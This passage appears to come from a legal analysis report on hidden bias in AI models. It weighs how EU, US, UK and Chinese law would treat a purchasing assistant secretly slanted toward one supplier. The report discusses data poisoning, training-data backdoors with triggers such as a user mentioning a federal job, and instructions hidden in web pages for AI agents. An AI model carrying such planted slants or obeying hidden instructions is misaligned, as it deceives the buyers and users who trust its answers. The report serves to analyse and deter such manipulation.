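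Both views are partly right, but how much each person stands to lose matters more than the size of the bias. For medical advice or life savings, a well-run test and evidence that users follow the advice could make a convincing case. For office furniture or a slight political slant, better detection wouldn't help much, because the case would still lack harm to individuals. The city has more promising options under other laws.

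### Other routes and their dates

| Law | Applies from | Does it help with the purchasing assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, on data poisoning | 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No, procurement isn't a listed use |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Only if the underlying model is among the most capable |
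| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Already applies | No, the officers aren't consumers |
| Directive on misleading advertising | Already applies | Possibly, if the bias counts as advertising for V |
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | No, unless the assistant is part of an online platform or search engine |
| Political advertising regulation | 10 October 2025 | No, but it may cover a paid political slant |
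| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, for products marketed from then on | No, it doesn't cover the city's financial losses |
| Public procurement directive | Already applies | Yes, if V tried to influence the award |

### Data poisoning and high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The digital omnibus postponed this requirement for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

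Even then, Article 15 will be more useful against outsiders than against a dishonest developer, who doesn't want to detect the bias. Systems intended to influence elections or voting are also on the high-risk list, but a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and a developer who planted a secret political slant wouldn't mention it there.

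### The largest models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its provider from these duties. A smaller model that the city runs on its own computers would usually be below the threshold.

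The voluntary Code of Practice, which helps providers show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks they must always assess. This category covers strategic attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially when people can't detect the influence. A planted political slant in a popular chatbot would fit that description much better than a planted preference for one furniture supplier.

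But a provider can assess how persuasive its model is without looking for a particular hidden loyalty. And someone who adds a bias by fine-tuning another company's model may not become a model provider. Under the guidelines described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models*, that normally requires a modification that uses roughly a third of the computing used for the original training, far more than fine-tuning on a few dozen poisoned examples takes.

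### Consumers, platforms and political advertising

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers from misleading and aggressive business practices. It does not require significant harm, so it is the better route for challenging a shopping assistant that secretly favours a sponsor. If a retailer's chatbot conceals that a company paid for recommendations, an authority can argue that the retailer hid its commercial intent, without having to prove that any shopper suffered large losses.

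The separate directive on misleading advertising also protects businesses. W could argue that the assistant's recommendations were disguised advertising for V that deceived buyers and injured a competitor. This argument is strongest if V paid for the recommendations.

The Digital Services Act bans interfaces on online platforms that deceive or manipulate users. A slanted answer isn't obviously part of an interface, and a standalone chatbot may not be a platform. The Act's duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU are more relevant. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate and risks from intentional manipulation of the service. A slight political lean in a model's answers could count as such a risk even if no single voter suffers significant harm.

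The political advertising regulation requires clear labels on political advertisements that identify the sponsor. If a party paid a developer to make a chatbot praise the party's policies, the answers could qualify as unlabelled political advertising. The regulation is harder to apply to a developer who slants a model out of personal conviction, because an authority would have to show that the answers were designed to influence a vote or a political decision.

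Data protection law can also apply if the bias depends on who the user is. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the General Data Protection Regulation requires fair processing of personal data and that regulators treat manipulative design as a breach. An assistant that gave different policy advice to identifiable government employees might violate this requirement, but one that reacted only to a city letterhead probably wouldn't.

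### Compensation and contracts

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability because an outsider contributed to the damage, for example by poisoning the data.

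These rules would help a patient injured by a medical AI assistant with a planted preference for an unsuitable drug, but not the city or W. Only natural persons can claim, and only for damage such as injury, destroyed private property or lost personal data. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under fault-based rules, so claims for financial loss depend mostly on contracts and national law.

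Procurement law is the most practical option for the purchasing office. A public buyer must treat bidders equally, and it can exclude a company that tried to influence its decision improperly. If emails show that V paid for the bias, the city can act on that evidence without proving significant harm or deciding whether published weights are an AI system. W may be able to challenge a recent award, but time limits are short.

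If an outsider broke into the supplier's systems to alter the weights or data, criminal law on computer attacks also applies. Publishing misleading pages on one's own website is unlikely to count as an attack, though it could be part of a fraud.

### Reporting a bias

The AI Act's reporting duties wouldn't normally require the city to report the purchasing assistant. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report them to national authorities as soon as they establish that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and generally within 15 days of learning of it. For high-risk systems, a serious incident means death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.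 Favouring one supplier over another is unlikely to qualify.

However, tampering with the model file on the city's own server could be a reportable cybersecurity incident. The EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, though national law determines whether the directive covers a city.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The Commission says the Article 5 bans have direct effect, so an affected person can ask a national court for an injunction without waiting for a regulator.

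### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. In another post in its series, the Future of Privacy Forum describes the enforcement arrangements as "highly fragmented and decentralized". The omnibus has since given the AI Office a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

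The Commission itself enforces the duties for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The power to evaluate models could matter more than the fines, because it might let the Commission see training records that customers never see. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

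No penalty for a hidden bias under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act seems to have attracted public attention yet, though a complaint to one of the many national authorities could easily go unnoticed. The best-known enforcement has concerned other problems. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its blue checkmark misled users about which accounts were verified. The AI Act's rules for AI models faced their first test over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

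## Covert manipulation under United States, British and Chinese law

A purchasing office in an American city would not have to show significant harm, which the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires. The most useful American laws concern deception, so the main question is whether somebody misled the buyer. British law is similar. China also bans some kinds of manipulation, but it requires public AI services to follow the state's line on political subjects.

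### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, it has to show three things:

1. A business made a representation, left something out or followed some other practice.
2. This was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably.
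3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to show that the practice actually deceived a particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. The company's motive doesn't matter either, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026).

If the supplier advertised the purchasing assistant as "impartial", the FTC would presume that express claim to be material. The relevant purchase is the city's purchase of the assistant, not of the desks, and a city would be unlikely to pay for a comparison tool that it knew favoured one bidder. A bias of eight percentage points could therefore be enough under US law, even though it may be too small to count as a material distortion under EU law.

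A supplier that didn't know about the bias could still be liable, because businesses need a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising. In one case Sayyed cites, the FTC accused IntelliVision of advertising its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. A supplier that promised impartial comparisons but never ran a matched-prompt test would be in a similar position.

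Public buyers can also benefit from Section 5. The FTC's case against Evolv, which sold weapons scanners to schools, ended in a settlement that let some schools cancel their contracts.

The case is harder if the supplier never mentioned impartiality, because the FTC would have to argue that selling a comparison tool implies it. Sayyed points out that when an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement, the agency needs other evidence, such as a survey of how customers understood it. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, adds that the FTC refused in its *International Harvester* decision to treat pure silence as deception, because almost any omission would then qualify.

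Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Under the FTC's 1980 policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so slightly worse bids might qualify if they cost 830 offices a total of half a million dollars a year. The European Commission's reading of the EU ban, by contrast, makes it difficult to build a case from many small losses. If the bids are equally good, the offices have lost nothing and deception is the better argument.

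Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, and a first violation usually leads to an order instead of a fine. In some privacy cases, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models trained on improperly obtained data. States have similar consumer laws, many of which let customers sue.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the FTC applied this reasoning to slanted AI answers in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The comment period closed on 31 July, and the agency doesn't appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads existing law.

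The FTC argues in its proposal that AI companies have led customers to expect the best answer the technology can give, so a company may deceive them if it deliberately steers answers towards other goals without telling them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that this covers "undisclosed ideological or other objectives", which would include a commercial preference for V. Hallucinations generally don't count as deception. Disclosure can protect a company, but a line buried in the terms of service isn't enough. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the company would have to tell users clearly and repeatedly.

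Moriarty points out that the legal argument concerns claims about a model, not statements by the model. A company may build a chatbot with strong political opinions if it doesn't lead customers to expect something else. The same argument would apply to a shopping assistant that served paid partners while its users expected it to serve only their own interests.

The proposal's weakest step is its assumption that the whole industry has made one implied promise. Sayyed objects that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, which nobody takes as a factual claim. The FTC also cites a report that people accept over 90% of AI answers without checking them, but this measures reliance on the answers, not beliefs about how companies train the models. Sayyed would limit the policy to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. For example,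 an investigator could test the claim "This tool ignores bidders' names" by swapping the names.

The proposal also addresses state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs", as the FTC (2026) says President Trump ordered. The agency argues that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict, and names Colorado's AI Act as an example. State Attorneys General (2026) urged the agency not to adopt the statement, partly because it assumes that models' answers are inherently neutral. Sayyed and Moriarty find the argument about state law weak, because a company could comply with Colorado's law and tell its customers that it does.

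### If V paid for the bias

Evidence that V paid makes the case much easier. The FTC has long considered advertising deceptive when it is disguised as independent advice, and the payment would show that the recommendations were advertising.

Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud, which covers schemes that use electronic communications to obtain money or property through material lies. They would have to prove intent to defraud, so emails between V and the developer would matter more than any test of the model. But they might not have to prove that the city lost money, so the city could be a victim of fraud even if the desks it received from V were good. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor lied about using a disadvantaged business as a supplier in order to win public painting work. The Supreme Court held that such a lie can be fraud even if the contractor never meant to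 cause a financial loss.

W could sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, which protects businesses. W would need to show that a false or misleading statement in commercial advertising caused it to lose sales. That may be difficult, because everything the assistant said about V might be true, and a court might not regard an answer to one officer as advertising.

### Hacking law and poisoned data

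The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Its provision most relevant to data poisoning is in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Damage includes anything that makes a system, its data or its programs less reliable or less available.

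Somebody who broke into the supplier's storage and edited the assistant's weights would very probably violate the Act. The case is less clear for an employee who had permission to edit the training data. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their authorized access merely by misusing information they're allowed to see. But that case concerned a different provision, and permission to use a computer doesn't include permission to damage it. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had sabotaged his employer's systems, even though his job gave him full access to them.

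It's unclear whether the Act covers somebody who only publishes poisoned text and waits for a developer to collect it. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues conclude that poisoning is probably a violation. Their example is an attacker who sends poisoned feedback to a running system, as internet users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. By contrast, the publisher of a web page sends nothing until the developer's software requests the page.

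A prosecutor could answer that the publisher's server still transmits the page, as the publisher intended. The Act also covers anyone who "causes" a transmission, and it requires the damage to be unauthorized regardless of who started the exchange. By the same reasoning, a person who puts a virus on a website is responsible for what it does to people who download it.

The defence would reply that a page praising V does nothing to the computer that collects it, and that the model changes only because the developer chose the page and trained on it. The model also still works, whereas the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* described the damage covered by the Act as technological harm, such as corrupted files. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, ask when innocuous inputs become malicious and when a system with an open-ended purpose counts as damaged.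 If slanted text were enough for liability, much ordinary marketing could be treated as hacking.

No court seems to have decided this. The case for liability is probably strongest for pages that contain a trigger followed by gibberish, since they have no other plausible purpose, and weakest for readable praise of V. A contractor who sends slanted examples directly to the developer falls in between, because the transmission is clear but the damage is arguable. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* describes a similar problem with instructions hidden in web pages for AI agents to read. The Act is hard to apply to them because Congress wrote it for people who deliberately access a system without permission.

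According to Proskauer's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the appeals court in *hiQ* found that access "without authorization" doesn't apply to public websites. The ruling protects people who collect public pages, but it doesn't settle how the law treats people who poison them.

A victim can also sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, usually only after losing at least $5,000 within a year. The suit must be filed within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The loss can include the cost of investigating and restoring the model, so invoices for that work are useful evidence. A first criminal offence under the Act's damage provision can bring up to ten years in prison if the losses reach the same threshold. The Act is much less useful against a developer that planted the bias itself, because the developer was entitled to change its own model.

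Examiners may worry that they would break the same law by testing a hosted model in ways the supplier's terms of service forbid. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues thought this was a real risk in some parts of the country before *Van Buren*. That decision reduced the risk, and since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security research. The supplier could still sue for breach of contract, so written permission is worth having.

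### Models the federal government buys

Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be truthful and objective when users ask for facts or analysis. It must also be ideologically neutral, which means that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its answers unless the user asked for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

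The exception makes the rule similar to this report's definition of covert output manipulation, because both depend on whether the user can find out about the slant. One of the test models described earlier would clearly break the rule, because it favours redistribution only when a federal employee asks about policy, and nothing in its answers reveals this. The preference for V is commercial, not ideological, so only the objectivity requirement might cover it.

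The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-26-04 in December 2025. Under this guidance, agencies must write both conditions into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, they must obtain an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model or its data, user guidance and a way to report answers that break the rules. They can ask for more about training, testing and changes made by other companies, but the guidance discourages them from demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights.

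These documents help against a slant that the developer is willing to admit. A developer that planted a hidden slant would leave it out of the documents, so a federal buyer should also run its own matched prompts. The buyer should also share the documents with its staff, since the people who read the model's answers don't have ready access to the contracting office's files.

The order binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them, but not the city, state governments or private customers. If a company breaks the rules, the agency can end its contract and charge it for removing the model. A company that knowingly makes false claims about compliance to get paid might also have to pay triple damages under the False Claims Act. That law gives whistleblowers a share of the money, which could encourage people who know about a planted bias to come forward.

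### State laws

No major state AI law directly bans a hidden commercial preference.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to hidden bias |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bans AI meant to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| California's frontier-model law (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
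| California's training-data law (AB 2013) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Requires developers to publish a summary of their training data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; applies from 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |
| Colorado's AI law (SB 26-189) | Enacted on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier act | Concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending |

The Texas law has a section on manipulation, but it applies only to a person who develops or deploys a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage one of the listed harms. It plainly doesn't cover the purchasing assistant. It would cover the model that Lamerton and Roger trained to urge extremists to act for one politician's benefit if somebody released that model in Texas for that purpose. Unlike the EU ban, which can apply to an unintended effect, the Texas law requires proof of intent, which an examiner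 can't establish from the model's answers alone.

Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation. A company also has a defence if it discovers the problem through its own testing, or if it follows a recognised risk framework such as the one published by NIST, the federal standards agency. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write voluntary guidance on protecting models from tampering. Defences like the one in Texas could give such guidance some legal weight.

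California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model that favors one supplier does far less harm than that. But the law also requires the largest developers to describe, in a published plan, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes, including changes by their own staff, and it protects certain employees who report serious dangers. An examiner could compare the plan with the company's records. The training-data summary is less useful because it describes datasets in general terms and doesn't identify who wrote a particular example.

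These state laws have survived several attempts to override them. According to Moriarty, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The president then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

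### Bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals on advanced AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

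The evaluators could matter most for hidden bias, since they might see training records that customers can't. But they would probably look first for dangerous abilities, and a model that slightly favours one furniture supplier isn't dangerous in that sense. None of these proposals would replace the city's own test.

### Is a slant protected speech?

The First Amendment limits how far American authorities can regulate slanted AI output. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal is unconstitutional. The groups compare it to a federal agency ordering newspapers either to change their editorial practices or to carry a prominent warning about their ideology, which they say almost everyone would call censorship.

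The groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's content choices as expression. They argue that developers make similar choices when they train a model, and that no neutral version exists for the government to restore. They also warn that a later administration could use the same power against answers about vaccines or the climate. Sayyed is more cautious about *Moody* because the Court didn't decide whether training an AI model is expression. He agrees, however, that the proposal is one-sided. Most of its examples concern left-wing ideology, and it exempts some safety refusals without explaining why users would expect them.

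The main reply is that American law already regulates deception and undisclosed sponsorship. Fraud has never had full constitutional protection. Broadcasters must identify who paid for a programme, and people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government generally have to register and label their material. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for legal, financial and medical guidance.

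The two sides agree on some points. The three groups accept that the FTC can act against specific false statements that cause commercial injury, and can police AI companies' marketing claims. If V paid for the bias, or the supplier falsely advertised impartiality, the government can act without judging anybody's opinions. If a developer trains its own political views into a chatbot and doesn't claim neutrality, the objection to government action is very strong, even though the slant may be covert as this report defines the term.

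A developer that promises "balanced" political answers and secretly slants them is a hard case, because a court would have to decide what balance means, and the groups are right that governments shouldn't do that. The court could avoid this problem if the model has a trigger, such as the user mentioning a federal job. An examiner can show that the trigger changes the answer to the same question without deciding which answer is fair. If the company had promised to treat all users alike, that promise would be plainly false. A slant that is always on is harder to regulate because it doesn't allow this comparison.

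### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the city would have to use general laws. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to do an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised and intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about causing such impairment is also enough, whereas the American damage provision requires intent. The maximum sentence under section 3 is normally ten years.

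The section clearly covers someone who breaks in and edits the weights. As in the United States, publishing poisoned pages is harder to classify, but an English case gives prosecutors some support. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The court held that a company which accepts emails in general doesn't thereby consent to emails sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that a developer that collects web pages doesn't consent to poisoned ones either. The defence would reply that Lennon sent the emails, whereas the developer fetched the pages. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) says only that penalties may apply under American or British law.

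The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no specific defence for security research, so an examiner in Britain should get written permission before testing someone else's system.

In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, including a failure to make commercial intent clear. These rules took effect in April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can enforce them with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. A shopping assistant that secretly promoted a sponsor's products would probably fall under these rules. A city government buying desks would not be protected, because the rules cover only consumers.

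The city's best claim would probably be under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which applies in England and Wales. If the supplier falsely said that the assistant was impartial and this persuaded the city to buy it, the city can claim damages. The supplier has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said, which would be difficult if it never tested for bias. If V paid for the bias, the city could also consider using the Procurement Act 2023 to exclude V from contracts for unduly influencing its decisions. Prosecutors could consider charges under the Fraud Act 2006, which requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause a loss, but not an actual loss.

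Secretly biasing a model's outputs for a foreign government could also be a crime under the National Security Act 2023. The offence requires a link to a foreign power, prohibited conduct such as misrepresentation, and an intended effect such as interfering with people's political choices.

### China

China regulates AI answers more directly than the other legal systems do. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that an organisation uses only internally. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent content that threatens state power or national unity, prevent discrimination, and improve the accuracy and reliability of answers.

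China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also cover algorithms that generate content. They forbid providers from manipulating rankings or search results, or otherwise interfering with how information appears, to influence public opinion or evade supervision. But they also require providers to promote mainstream values, so whether a political slant is lawful depends largely on whose views it favours. A developer that quietly slanted answers towards an investor's political views could be punished, while one that slanted them towards the official account of a historical event would be meeting that requirement. Both slants could be covert output manipulation as defined here if nobody told the users.

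China also has detailed standards for training data. The committee that writes its cybersecurity standards published basic security requirements for generative AI in 2024, and a national standard based on them, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, providers must check a source before using it and reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items, and at least 96% of these must be acceptable.

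This check would do little against a planted bias. Chaudhari and colleagues used 25 poisoned examples in 10,000 to get a model to advertise a fictional shop. A sample of 4,000 would contain about ten of them, so even a reader who recognised every one would find 99.75% of the sample acceptable. The document lists unfair competition among the risks to look for, but a short text praising V wouldn't look like unfair competition.

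The 2024 document also limits refusals. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it must not answer, but no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. To meet the second requirement, a developer has to make the model give acceptable answers to sensitive questions rather than decline them all, so the model may give a slanted answer where it would otherwise have refused openly.

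Chinese regulators can require a provider to explain the source, size and labelling of its training data. That could help them trace a bias planted by an outsider, although a foreign customer has no right to see the results. Article 286 of the Criminal Law covers people who cause serious consequences by unlawfully altering data or programs in a computer system. For W, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits commercial bribery and misleading publicity.

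China's measures don't apply to a British or American city that downloads a Chinese model, but any slant the developer trained into the model to comply with those measures remains in the weights. A local supplier that builds an assistant on such a model and advertises it as neutral is responsible for that claim under its own country's law.

### Legal routes by actor

| Actor | Conduct | Legal route | What must be proved |
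|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or supplier | Plants a bias and advertises the assistant as impartial | US: FTC Act and state consumer laws. UK: consumer law, or misrepresentation for a city | A false or misleading claim that mattered to the buyer; for damages in the UK, also a loss |
| Supplier that didn't know | Advertises impartiality without testing for it | US: FTC Act. UK: misrepresentation | US: no reasonable basis for the claim. UK: a false claim that led to the purchase, after which the supplier must justify its belief |
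| V | Pays for the bias | US: wire fraud. UK: Fraud Act and exclusion from contracts. China: Anti-Unfair Competition Law | For fraud, dishonest intent and a deception about something important; for the other routes, bribery or improper influence |
| Intruder | Breaks in and edits the weights | US: Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. UK: Computer Misuse Act. China: Criminal Law, Article 286 | Unauthorised interference, plus intent in the US, intent or recklessness in the UK and serious consequences in China |
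| Contractor or employee | Slips slanted examples into the training data | The same hacking laws, and breach of contract | That permission to handle the data didn't include permission to corrupt it, and that the model was damaged |
| Web publisher | Posts poisoned text for developers to collect | The same hacking laws, but unsettled | That publishing the text counts as causing unauthorised damage, and that the publisher intended it |
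| Company selling to a US agency | Hides an ideological slant | Contract terms under Executive Order 14319; False Claims Act | An intentional slant that users couldn't readily discover; for triple damages, a knowing and material falsehood |
| Developer or deployer in Texas | Builds or uses AI to encourage violence, self-harm or crime | Texas AI act | Intent to encourage the harm |
| Foreign state or its agent | Has a political slant planted | US: foreign-agent registration law. UK: National Security Act | The link to the foreign state, and political work without registration (US) or misrepresentation meant to interfere (UK) |
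| Provider of a public service in China | Slants answers to sway public opinion for a private interest | Rules on recommendation algorithms | That the provider used the algorithm to interfere with how information appears |
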